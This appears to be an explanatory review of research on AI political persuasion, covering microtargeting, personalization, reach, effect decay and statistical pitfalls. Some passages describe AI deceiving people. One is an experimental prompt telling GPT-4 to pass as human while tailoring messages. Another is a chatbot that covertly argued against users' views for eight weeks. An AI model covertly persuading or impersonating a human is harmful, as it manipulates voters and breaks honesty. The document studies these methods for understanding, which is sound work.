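# Personalization, microtargeting and volume in AI political persuasion

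## What personalization, microtargeting, volume and exposure mean

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people think about a candidate, a party or a policy, or what they do about it. Campaigns, interest groups and governments have long used leaflets, advertisements and doorstep visits to persuade people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offer a new way to do this because they can write fluent text on request and keep arguing for as long as the other person replies. In October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described American campaigns trying out AI text messaging to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

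AI could add to political persuasion by tailoring messages to individuals, by making every message more convincing, or by making messages so cheap to produce that more people see them. These mechanisms have different limits, and evidence about one is weak evidence about another.

### From Cambridge Analytica to language models

Concern about data-driven persuasion predates language models and became widely known through Cambridge Analytica, the brand name of a political consultancy called SCL. In 2014 SCL signed a contract with a company belonging to Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had built a personality quiz app for Facebook. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people in total. Kogan used quiz answers and "likes" to model personality traits, and SCL eventually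 received data on about 30 million American voters.

In its final findings, sent to Parliament in a letter, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), concluded that SCL's methods were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". The ICO thought SCL's marketing material exaggerated in advertising over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. SCL's predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the original data than for those in it, and some of its own staff were sceptical. SCL used its scores to find clusters of similar people whom a campaign could target with advertisements, but the ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data. It found no involvement in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries, although *How will advanced AI systems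 impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) still listed that referendum among the firm's targets. The investigation concerned the handling of data and did not estimate how many people changed their minds because of the advertisements.

Cambridge Analytica's kind of targeting was limited in practice because people still had to write the advertisements. Language models removed most of that cost. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) described the resulting fear that a model connected to an existing database of personal data could write a separate message for every voter, in practically unlimited numbers and for very little money. Summerfield's group judged at the time that the models' main potential was to produce text of roughly human quality quickly and cheaply. That judgement is now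 out of date, since models changed more minds than championship debaters and professional canvassers did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

### How a persuasion experiment works

Nearly all the numbers in this field come from one type of experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports three such studies with 76,977 British adults. Participants first rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to a conversation with a model instructed to argue for that opinion or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average second rating minus the control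 group's average second rating.

Suppose both groups start at 40, the treated group ends at 49 and the control group ends at 41. The effect is 8 percentage points, not 9, because the control group also moved one point without a persuasive conversation, perhaps because answering the same question twice made people think about it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including age and stubbornness, so a gap larger than chance would produce must come from the conversation.

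Studies differ in what the control group does and in whether attitudes are measured beforehand. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, so the act of chatting with a machine can't explain a difference between the groups. Hackenburg and Margetts did not measure attitudes beforehand, and their control group answered the questions without reading a message. Random assignment makes it legitimate to skip the first measurement, which mainly adds precision by letting the analyst allow for where each person started.

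An effect of 8 points on a 0–100 scale means that average agreement moved by 8 points, not that 8% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, AI moved average agreement by about 13 points, yet 48% of the initial opponents who talked to the AI ended up supporting the stance. Some researchers do use percentage points for shares of people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reported that one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread) and translated this into 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. Those 21 points count people giving a different answer, so they aren't directly comparable to 13 points on a scale.

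Relative percentages can also cause confusion. In the 2025 studies, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, which the researchers also expressed as 41% more persuasive. Both figures are correct, but only the 2.94 points can be used directly to calculate how far opinion moved.

### Whom to contact, which message to send, what to write

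Potency is the persuasive effect of one message or conversation on a person who receives it. The experiments measure potency, since researchers pay people to read the message or hold the conversation.

Suppose a campaign for a new railway line spends its whole budget on undecided voters in three districts. Choosing whom to contact is audience selection, and the campaign can do it with a single leaflet. Microtargeting, as used here, means using data about people to choose which already written message each of them gets. The campaign might have five leaflets, on jobs, commuting times, pollution, house prices and local pride, and choose one for each household. Personalization means changing the content itself for one person. For example, the campaign might give a model the facts that a voter is 58, drives to work and distrusts the city council, and have it write or adapt an argument for that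 voter. A generic message is one that a human or machine writes to persuade anyone, without data about the recipient.

The gain from personalization is the effect of a personalized message minus the effect of a generic message on the same issue. If a personalized message moves people by 8 points and a generic one written by the same model moves them by 7.5, the gain is half a point. Both microtargeting and personalization depend on people responding differently to the same message, which researchers call treatment-effect heterogeneity. If a leaflet about jobs works best for every household, the campaign gains nothing by sending different leaflets to different households.

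Volume is the number of messages or conversations someone produces, whether or not anyone sees them. Exposure is how many people see the content and how often each of them sees it. A program that posts a million comments under videos nobody watches has a volume of a million and an exposure close to zero.

### How the terms run together

Researchers use these words loosely. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, presented microtargeting and "personalized persuasion" as the same thing. Hackenburg and Margetts put "microtargeting" in their title, but their experiment tested personalization, with GPT-4 writing a new text for each participant based on one to nine personal attributes. As a result, a reader may take a finding about choosing among finished advertisements as a forecast for machine-written letters, or the reverse.

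News coverage of Cambridge Analytica blurred the distinction between selecting an audience and writing for individuals. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, the media wrote extensively about the power of personalized influence operations. The ICO's evidence describes something closer to audience selection, with scores that sorted voters into groups worth advertising to, and does not show that anyone wrote messages for individuals.

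Personalization is also credited with making AI more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents personal information about the participants. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two humans without it. That comparison changes both the debater and the access to personal information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the effect of personalization, and in Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) that difference is no longer statistically significant. The 81.2% figure has nevertheless been repeated as a finding about personalization, including by Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) in *Successive Training Stages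 and Large Language Model Persuasion*, who used it to work out how many participants they needed. Their own experiment, designed to compare training methods, could not isolate the effect of personalization because every model-written text was personalized and only the neutral control text was not.

Under the heading "personalized persuasion at scale", *Artificial Influence* (2023) warns that somebody could directly persuade millions of people at once and shift mass opinion in a short time. The phrase combines personalization and volume into a single danger. But a television broadcast of one generic speech also reaches millions at once, and the phrase obscures the separate question of whether tailoring adds anything to that reach.

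Campaign texting illustrates the difference between volume and exposure. American campaigns send billions of text messages in an election cycle, but that count of messages sent doesn't show how many people read past the first line.

Potency in experiments also doesn't guarantee influence in the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasted the large effects in experiments with the lack of evidence for AI persuasion in the wild. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, warned that turning the ability into real-world influence may be harder. Large experimental effects are compatible with the lack of real-world evidence if potency is high and exposure is low, because even a very persuasive chatbot changes no votes among people who never discuss politics with it.

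"Personalization" can also mean that a chatbot remembers earlier conversations and adapts to them, without anyone trying to persuade the user. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project (2026) asked 160 American users to put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with memory on and with memory off (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*). With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This lean is a side effect of a product feature and pushes people towards the party they already support, so it differs from what experiments on deliberate persuasion measure.

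### A simple accounting

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on the effects of online content, starts from the observation that mass impact depends both on how persuasive a message is per person and on how many people are exposed to it. Adding a term for time gives a simple formula:

total attitude change = people reached × effect per person reached × share of the effect that lasts

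The result is measured in scale points, summed over people. A hypothetical campaign might reach 100,000 people and move them by an average of 2 points. If the effect doesn't fade, the last term is 1 and the total is 200,000 points. That total could come from 100,000 people who each moved by 2 points, or from 5,000 who each moved by 40 while the rest didn't move.

Now the campaign buys personal data, and personalization makes its message 5% more effective. The effect per person rises from 2 to 2.1 points, and the total rises from 200,000 to 210,000. If the campaign instead keeps the generic message and doubles its reach, the total becomes 400,000. It would have needed only 5,000 more readers of the generic message to match the gain from personalization. Personalization would have had to double the effect to 4 points per person to match the gain from doubling the reach.

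A 5% improvement in any of the factors raises the total by 5%, so the arithmetic alone does not favour reach. The best factor to improve depends on how far a persuader can raise each one in practice, and at what price. The example combines a small gain in persuasiveness with a large increase in reach because the evidence suggests this is realistic. Personal data added less than half a point to the persuasive effect of conversations in the 2025 studies, and the essay on digital persuasion argues that exposure varies far more between pieces of content than persuasiveness does.

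In the formula, personalization and microtargeting can change the effect per person, as can better arguments or a better model. Audience selection can change both the number of people reached and the effect per person, because a campaign may look for people who are easy to reach or easy to persuade. Volume is not a term in the formula and matters only when it leads to exposure, either by reaching additional people or through repeated contact that changes the effect on the same people.

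Counting only the persuasion that lasts can greatly reduce a campaign's total effect. In the 2025 studies, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained one month after the conversations. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the people they could reach again five to ten months later. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers estimated that 14% of it had survived. At that rate, the invented campaign would keep 28,000 of its 200,000 points, though whether that is a lot depends on when the vote takes place.

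Multiplying the terms is safe only if they do not depend on one another, and often they do. Personalization needs data, so a campaign that sends only personalized messages may miss everyone it knows nothing about. Conversations persuade people more than short messages do, but the median conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few voters will give a campaign that much time without being paid. A larger audience may also be less receptive if the campaign contacted its most promising voters first.

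In Kalla's field experiment, 3,160 people were randomly assigned to an ordinary chatbot, an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of the quiet version moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. On the yes-or-no question, the effect was 1 percentage point for the quiet version and 21 for the open conversation. Multiplying the open conversation's effect by the number of people who use chatbots would therefore be a large error, because it would combine the effect of one kind of contact with the reach of another.

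## How much targeting can add: the limit set by differences between people

Microtargeting relies on differences between people, and those differences limit how much it can add. Personal data can bring a campaign closer to that limit but can't raise it.

### When matching pays

Suppose a campaign knew exactly how far each of its messages would move each person. The most that microtargeting could add is

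gain = average over people of the effect of the best message for each − average effect of the single best message for all

The first term describes a campaign that sends each person the message that works best on them. The second describes one that sends everyone the message with the highest average effect. With perfect knowledge, the gain from targeting can easily be zero, but it can't be negative, because a targeting campaign can always send everyone that same message.

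In the two invented cases below, a campaign has two messages and an audience of two equal-sized groups. Effects are in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Case | Message | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| First | B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| First | Best for each group | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Second | A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | B | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | Best for each group | 6 | 4 | 5 |

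In the first case, sending everyone the same message moves people by 4 points on average, whichever message is used. Matching messages to groups moves them by 5.5 points, a gain of 1.5. In the second case, message A works better in both groups, so even a campaign with perfect data would send A to everyone and gain nothing from targeting. Group 1 moves 2 points more than group 2 with either message, which would help the campaign decide whom to contact but not what to send them. Targeting messages helps only when different people respond best to different messages.

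The measured gain also depends on the comparison used. In the first case, comparing matched messages with deliberately mismatched ones would show an advantage of 3 points, twice the true gain, because the mismatched campaign averages only 2.5. This comparison is unrealistic because no sensible campaign would send everyone the wrong message.

### What noise does to the gain

Real campaigns have to estimate these effects by testing messages on samples of people, and they sometimes pick the wrong message. In the first case, a wrong choice lowers the effect by 3 points in either group. Choosing wrongly a quarter of the time reduces the targeted average from 5.5 to 4.75, which halves the gain from targeting, and choosing wrongly half the time eliminates it.

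Noise can also make targeting appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose two messages work equally well on everyone, and a campaign tests them in two groups with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1 point per estimate. If the campaign picks the message that scored higher in each group, it will tend to pick the one whose score was inflated by chance. On average, targeting will appear to gain nearly 0.2 points. If the campaign divides the same test sample into eight groups, the standard error doubles and the apparent gain rises to more than 0.7 points, although the true gain is still zero. The campaign can avoid mistaking chance for a real gain by testing the chosen messages again on new people.

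### Beyond a fixed menu

The formula assumes a fixed set of messages, but a language model can add to that set. In the second case, where targeting gained nothing, a model might write a message C that moves group 2 by 7 points and group 1 by 2. Sending A to group 1 and C to group 2 would then average 6.5 points, 1.5 more than sending A to everyone. Experiments with a handful of finished ads therefore can't set an upper limit on what targeting could add when a model writes new messages.

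But the same model can also write a better generic message, which raises the second term of the formula as well as the first. And a message written for one person can't be tested on a thousand similar people without becoming an ordinary targeted ad, so the model has to predict what will work. LSE Impact of Social Sciences (2025) described an intermediate technique called nano-targeting, which splits a message into components and swaps them to fit each person's predicted responses, and called its advantage over broadly appealing messages an open question. Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage for GPT-4's tailored messages over its generic ones.

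### How much campaign ads differ in their effects

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) is the largest direct test of these differences in an American presidential race. The researchers ran a new experiment in each of 29 weeks of the 2016 campaign, making 59 comparisons with 34,000 people and 49 real ads. Participants watched one or two campaign ads, or an ad for car insurance, then rated the candidates and said how they intended to vote. The average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

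Individual estimates were much more extreme. The largest positive one was 0.43 points on the rating scale, according to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, and a few others were large in the wrong direction. Most of this variation was sampling noise, since each week had only 1,000 or 2,000 participants. After allowing for the noise, Coppock and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation across experiments of 0.07 points for ratings and 2 percentage points for votes. They pointed out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, theorists might have tried to explain differences that were mostly chance.

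The effects also varied little with the factors political scientists expected to matter. Attack ads did about as well as promotional ones, independents were no easier to move than partisans, and living in a battleground state made little difference. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones (0.11 points against roughly zero), but Republicans did not show this pattern. This kind of difference might have helped Hillary Clinton's campaign choose an audience, but it is of little use for choosing messages, because her campaign would only have sent ads that favored her.

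Coppock and colleagues concluded that expensive efforts to target or tailor ads "require careful consideration". Their results imply that targeting can add only a little in absolute terms, but the average ad has such a small effect that even a little could be a large percentage gain. As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign has five ads that are equally effective overall, but whose effects on vote intention vary independently from group to group with a standard deviation of 2 points. Choosing the best ad for each group would gain about 2.3 points, more than three times the average ad's effect. A real gain would be smaller, because campaigns make mistakes and because some of the variation comes from ads that work better on everybody or from people who respond more to every ad.

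The evidence for uniformity is also incomplete. A test across subgroups rejected the idea that effects on candidate ratings were all the same, though the estimated spread was only 0.15 points. For votes, the errata corrected the corresponding p-value from 0.96 to 0.096, so the data are much less consistent with perfect uniformity than the article first suggested. Coppock and colleagues also did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, the traits that psychological targeting relies on, because they spent their budget on many short surveys instead of a few long ones. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), studying an archive of 617 campaign ads, likewise found differences between ads that were small but large enough to matter to a campaign.

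### Letting an algorithm choose the ad

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, measured the gain almost exactly as the formula defines it. They made video ads for an immigration bill, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, and for universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one randomly chosen ad or read only basic information about the policy. A machine-learning model used their answers to predict which ad would work best on each kind of person.

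The second phase tested the predictions on more than 5,000 new people, which guards against mistaking noise for a benefit of targeting. Some of them saw an ad picked at random, some saw the ad that had performed best overall, and some saw the ad that the model picked for them. A control group again read only the basic information. The researchers also varied the number of personal characteristics the model used, from one to four.

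Targeting ads by a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, was 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best ad, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. If the best single ad moved people by 2 points, targeting would add another 1.4 points. Adding characteristics such as age and moral values brought no further benefit.

One characteristic may have been enough because party affiliation already captures most of the predictable differences in how people respond to political ads. Noise is another likely reason. Suppose each of ten ads per policy had about 1,000 viewers in the first phase. One yes-or-no characteristic divides each ad's viewers into two groups of 500, and four such characteristics divide them into 16 groups of about 60. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of a group's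 average rises from 1.3 points to nearly 4, which is larger than the total effect of many ads. Machine-learning models reduce this problem by pooling data across similar groups, but they can't remove it, so more data about each person doesn't help much without a larger sample.

Targeting on more characteristics can help in other settings. In *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, an experiment on messages about energy-efficient light bulbs, targeting on the twenty most informative characteristics lowered a measure of energy use from 1.88 under the best uniform message to 1.84. Targeting on ten characteristics lowered it from 1.87 to 1.86.

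Tappin and colleagues obtained the 70% figure when all the ads argued for the same policy, and even then the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies. In a second experiment they used targeting to decide which policy to talk to each person about, and the advantage was smaller. Under the formula, matching gains nothing if one ad is the strongest in every group or if all the ads work about equally well on everyone, so the gain will differ from one set of ads to the next. This could explain the smaller advantage in the second experiment. Nearly everybody may be easier to persuade of one policy than the other, in which case a campaign that talks only about that policy is already close to the best it can do.

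David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting is often worth doing but is "clearly not mind control". He added that an online seller sees who buys and can keep improving its targeting, whereas a political campaign rarely learns whose mind it changed.

A much larger effect appeared in an experiment six days before the 2020 presidential election. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, showed 1,500 people one of five real Trump ads attacking Joe Biden, chosen at random. A model then learned to predict people's opinion of Biden from the ad they had seen and nine characteristics, including age, race, ideology and interest in the news. The next 900 people each saw the ad that the model predicted would hurt Biden most. Over the whole sample, targeting had no detectable effect. But among the 586 people who identified with neither party and had not yet voted, targeting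 raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1.

There are good reasons to treat those numbers cautiously. Jacobs-Harukawa tested three outcomes in each of three partisan groups, and only two of the nine results were statistically significant. The result for voting was not significant in a different type of regression. The experiment also assigned people to the two groups by when they took the survey, not at random, although the two stages were less than an hour apart and checks found no systematic differences. Because everyone saw an ad, the experiment can't show how much any of the ads persuaded people.

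The comparison is also more generous to targeting than the one in the formula, because the untargeted group saw random ads instead of the single best one. Jacobs-Harukawa attributed 98% of the effect on unaligned voters to better matching and the rest to showing the stronger ads more often. But the share attributed to matching can still overstate what targeting adds over sending everyone the best ad. Suppose message A moves two equal groups by 6 and 3 points, and message B moves them by 2 and 4. Random allocation averages 3.75 points and matching averages 5. The whole 1.25-point difference counts as better matching, because each message still goes to half the people. Sending A to everyone would average 4.5, however, so targeting adds only half a point over the best single message. Jacobs-Harukawa tried to choose ads that appealed to different audiences so that none would beat all the others,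 which should reduce this problem.

Jacobs-Harukawa estimates that a 7.1-point loss among unaligned voters would have flipped Arizona, which Biden won by 0.3 percentage points. The estimate does not account for the effect fading after the survey. The experiment adds to Coppock and colleagues' work by searching across many combinations of characteristics, where they had looked mainly at party. Its results leave open the possibility that targeting works on a minority of voters while barely moving the average.

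### Personality-matched ads and who got to see them

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting comes from consumer advertising. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by their "likes" instead. They used a database of personality tests to identify pages that attracted people with high or low scores on a trait. Fans of "Stargate", for instance, tended to be introverted, and fans of "Making People Laugh" extraverted.

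In a campaign for a British beauty retailer, researchers aimed five ads designed for introverts and five designed for extraverts at both audiences. Women whose ads matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women whose ads did not. A second campaign, for a crossword app, matched ads to people's openness to experience, roughly a taste for novelty over convention. People were 1.31 times as likely to install the app if the ad matched.

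Both figures compare matching with mismatching. The gain formula can also be applied to Matz and colleagues' counts if the two audiences in each campaign are treated as equally large. The table gives responses per 100,000 people reached.

| Campaign and outcome | Best ads for each audience | Best single set of ads for both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, purchases | 15.1 | 13.6 | 1.5 |
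| Beauty retailer, clicks | 336 | 336 | 0 |
| Crossword app, installs | 746 | 746 | 0 |
| Crossword app, clicks | 1,542 | 1,357 | 185 |

For the retailer, the 54% advantage shrinks to 11%, because the ads aimed at introverts did fairly well with everyone. Even that 11% rests on a difference of 117 purchases against 90 among extraverted women, which chance could plausibly explain. For the app, the ad aimed at conventional people had the higher install rate in both audiences, as message A did in the second invented case, so a company that cared only about installs could have shown it to everybody.

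The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to people who liked similar games and who were, on average, introverted. A gentle ad about winding down after a hard day got 30% more clicks and 15% more installs per person reached than the company's usual loud one. But the researchers did not show the two ads to an extraverted audience. The gentle ad may have done better partly because it was a better ad in general, although Matz and colleagues reported additional evidence that this was not the whole explanation.

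Eckles and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2018, arguing that Facebook's delivery algorithms could have distorted the results. When someone opens Facebook, ads compete in an automatic auction, and the winner depends partly on a prediction of how that person will respond. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people. If the algorithms happened to show the extraverted ads to keen cosmetics buyers among extraverts but not among introverts, purchases would show a matching effect even if the content of the ads made no difference.

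Matz and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Eckles et al.* that delivery algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but argued that they were highly unlikely to explain this pattern of results. Later evidence shows the general threat is serious. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), several of them employees of Facebook's owner, Meta, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign. In 22% of the comparisons of audience characteristics, the people who saw different versions differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. The figure was 0.16% in tests that compared people eligible to see an ad with a randomly chosen group from whom Meta withheld it.

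Those tests took place in 2025 and can't show what happened in Matz and colleagues' campaigns. But in the crossword campaign, the ad for open-minded people reached 29,277 people in the matching audience and only 8,926 in the other, so delivery was uneven, whatever the cause. An advertiser may not mind, because it pays for the combined result of an ad and its delivery. A researcher who wants to know whether personality changes how people respond to a message needs to separate the two, and Braun and Schwartz (2024) argued that platforms have little incentive to make this possible. Burtch and colleagues found 20 tests with closely matched settings and no sign of imbalance, which suggests that careful advertisers can at least reduce the problem.

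### Attention or persuasion?

Participants in the political experiments had to watch the ad, whereas Facebook users could scroll past it. If tailoring mainly makes people stop and look, it increases the number of people reached rather than the effect on each of them, and survey experiments won't measure that benefit.

The results of Matz and colleagues' campaigns are inconsistent on whether matching works by drawing attention. The gentle ad for the puzzle game raised clicks by more than it raised installs, and the share of clickers who installed the game fell from 58% to 51%. In the crossword campaign, targeting increased clicks but not installs. Both results suggest an effect on attention. But at the beauty retailer, matching raised purchases and made no difference to clicks. UniSA (2018) quoted the marketing scientist Byron Sharp, who noted that the highest click rate in that campaign came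 from introverts looking at ads for extraverts. This counts against the idea that matching draws attention, but it doesn't explain the rise in purchases. Buying make-up is also quite different from changing one's mind about immigration, so the result may not apply to political persuasion.

Political studies often don't measure attitude change either. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that people judged political ads more persuasive when the ads matched their personality, even after a warning. But people may rate an ad highly because they like its tone, without changing their opinion of the policy. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford observed that the differences between ads and between people in one personality-matching study were far larger than the effect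 of matching.

If attention is the main benefit, a campaign may not need much personal data of its own. Meta's software already tries to show each ad to the people most likely to respond, even when the campaign wrote the ad for everyone.

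## Political messages written by AI for individual readers

Researchers disagree on whether a written message is more persuasive when a language model tailors it to the reader. Two teams gave GPT-4 demographic and political data about readers, measured the readers' opinions, and found no reliable gain in persuasion from tailoring. Two others matched messages to readers' personalities, mostly asked people to rate the messages, and found small gains.

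### Writing from a voter file

In July 2023, Hackenburg and Margetts connected GPT-4 to an online survey so it could write political messages while participants waited. The 8,587 Americans in the final sample first reported ten facts about themselves: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. Campaigns can find similar information in voter databases.

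The researchers then randomly divided people into four groups. About a tenth read no message and served as the control group, 16% read a generic message, and 64% read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of their true attributes. The remaining tenth read a message tailored to attributes they did not have. This last group helps separate the benefit of a correct match from any effect of tailored writing itself.

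The prompt for the tailored messages described the model as an expert in microtargeting, listed the attributes of "person X" and asked for about 200 words that would persuade this person. It also told the model to pass for a human and not to mention the attributes. The generic prompt was similar but asked for an argument that would persuade "a person". Each participant then answered five questions about one of four issues. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

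| Issue | Correct attributes | False attributes | Generic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The weighted average gives more weight to the more precise estimates, but the three kinds of message rank in the same order in a simple average. Correctly tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than generic ones and 1.71 points better than falsely tailored ones, though neither difference was statistically significant.

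The results varied widely by issue. On China and NATO, correctly tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than generic ones, by 4.65 and 2.75 points respectively. On digital privacy they were 1.65 points more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong person did just as well on that issue, so accurate data is very unlikely to explain the difference. No message had much effect on opinions about renewable energy, which already had very high support.

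Hackenburg and Margetts also pointed out that a single message raised support for the stance against stronger digital privacy rights by nearly 50%. This is the same effect as in the table, expressed as a percentage of a very low starting level.

Using more data about the reader did not reliably make messages more persuasive. Each additional attribute raised the effect by an average of 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. No single attribute, including party, worked significantly better than the others. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people, but the researchers also looked for differences by gender, education, party, political engagement and religion and found none, so the age difference could be due to chance.

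Hackenburg and Margetts offered three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may simply appeal to nearly everyone, so tailoring would add little. GPT-4 may also have represented the beliefs of different groups inaccurately. Earlier research had compared the answers of nine language models with the real opinions of 22 American demographic groups and found large gaps, even when a model was instructed to answer as a member of the group. Finally, training may have led the models to rely on stereotypes. Developers use people's ratings of answers to adjust a model's behaviour, which can push it towards the most common view in each group, and a message written for the typical Democrat may put off a Democrat with different views.

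None of these explanations fits every issue. If readers' attributes made no difference to which arguments work, messages tailored to the wrong person should have done as well as messages tailored to the right one, as they did on digital privacy. On NATO, though, messages tailored to the wrong person moved people by less than a point, so it clearly mattered who the message was for, yet GPT-4's generic messages still did best. Tailoring may also have made the text slightly unnatural, since readers of correctly tailored messages were 3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to think AI had written them.

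Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, predicted that customized messages would persuade people more than generic ones, but they too found no clear difference. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on how schools handle controversial political topics, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. For the customized messages, it received the person's self-reported age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology. Both kinds of message moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points compared with control groups.

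To check what the customization had changed, Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize the main argument of every message in one sentence, then compared the summaries and the full texts by computer. The full texts of customized and generic messages formed separate clusters, but the summaries overlapped heavily. The researchers found this reassuring because it meant they had varied the presentation while holding the substance constant. But it also means that GPT-4 made much the same case to everyone in different words, so the result offers little evidence about campaigns that give different arguments to different groups, such as commuters and pensioners.

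### What the null results rule out

In the first GPT-4 experiment, the average for correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly from the average for generic messages or for falsely tailored ones. But the generic and falsely tailored averages differed significantly from each other, by 3.08 points, so the correctly tailored average cannot equal both. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that two kinds of message had the same effect.

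A 95% confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. Hackenburg and Margetts reported a P-value of 0.226 for the comparison of correctly tailored and generic messages. This is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as 1.37 points if the true difference were zero. It corresponds to a gap of about 1.21 standard errors, so one standard error is about 1.13 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an approximate interval for the gain from personalization:

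−1.37 ± 1.96 × 1.13, or about −3.6 to +0.9 points

Personalization may therefore have reduced the generic message's 6.2-point effect by more than half, or increased it by as much as about a seventh. The data are hard to reconcile with a gain close to the 70% that Tappin and colleagues got by choosing among tested ads, which would have been more than 4 points here. The range is wider for particular issues. For digital privacy, the same calculation gives about −0.7 to +4.0 points, so a large gain on that issue remains possible.

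Argyle and colleagues reported that their experiments had a good chance of detecting a difference of 2 points or more between messages, and a later calculation lowered that to about 1.5 points. They concluded that any gain from customization must be much smaller than persuasion theorists usually suppose. But their messages moved people by only about 3 points, so a gain of 1 point would make a message a third more effective, and these experiments could easily have missed it.

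Showing that a difference is negligible requires an equivalence test, in which researchers first decide how small a difference counts as negligible. Carrella and colleagues used this test to study popups warning readers that a political ad seemed tailored to their personality. They counted any change smaller than 0.126 points on a five-point rating scale as negligible, using the default threshold of a tenth of the ratings' standard deviation. In one of their three studies, the popup lowered ratings by a statistically significant 0.063 points, but the whole confidence interval lay within the negligible range.

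The effect of personalization in the GPT-4 experiment is the opposite case, because it was not statistically significant but could be large. The interval's upper limit is a gain of about 0.9 points, so a campaign that needs at least 1 point to justify buying data could reasonably conclude that this way of tailoring messages falls short. But the interval also includes a loss of 3 points, so the campaign could not conclude that tailored and generic messages are equally persuasive.

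### Messages matched to personality

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied openness to experience, the taste for novelty that the crossword-app campaign had also used. They used a language model to estimate how much the text of ten political ads that had run on Facebook in the United Kingdom would appeal to open-minded people. More than 1,200 participants in two studies rated the ads' persuasiveness from 1 to 5, then filled in a questionnaire on their own openness. For each standard deviation of difference between the reader's openness and the ad's, the rating fell by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in the other.

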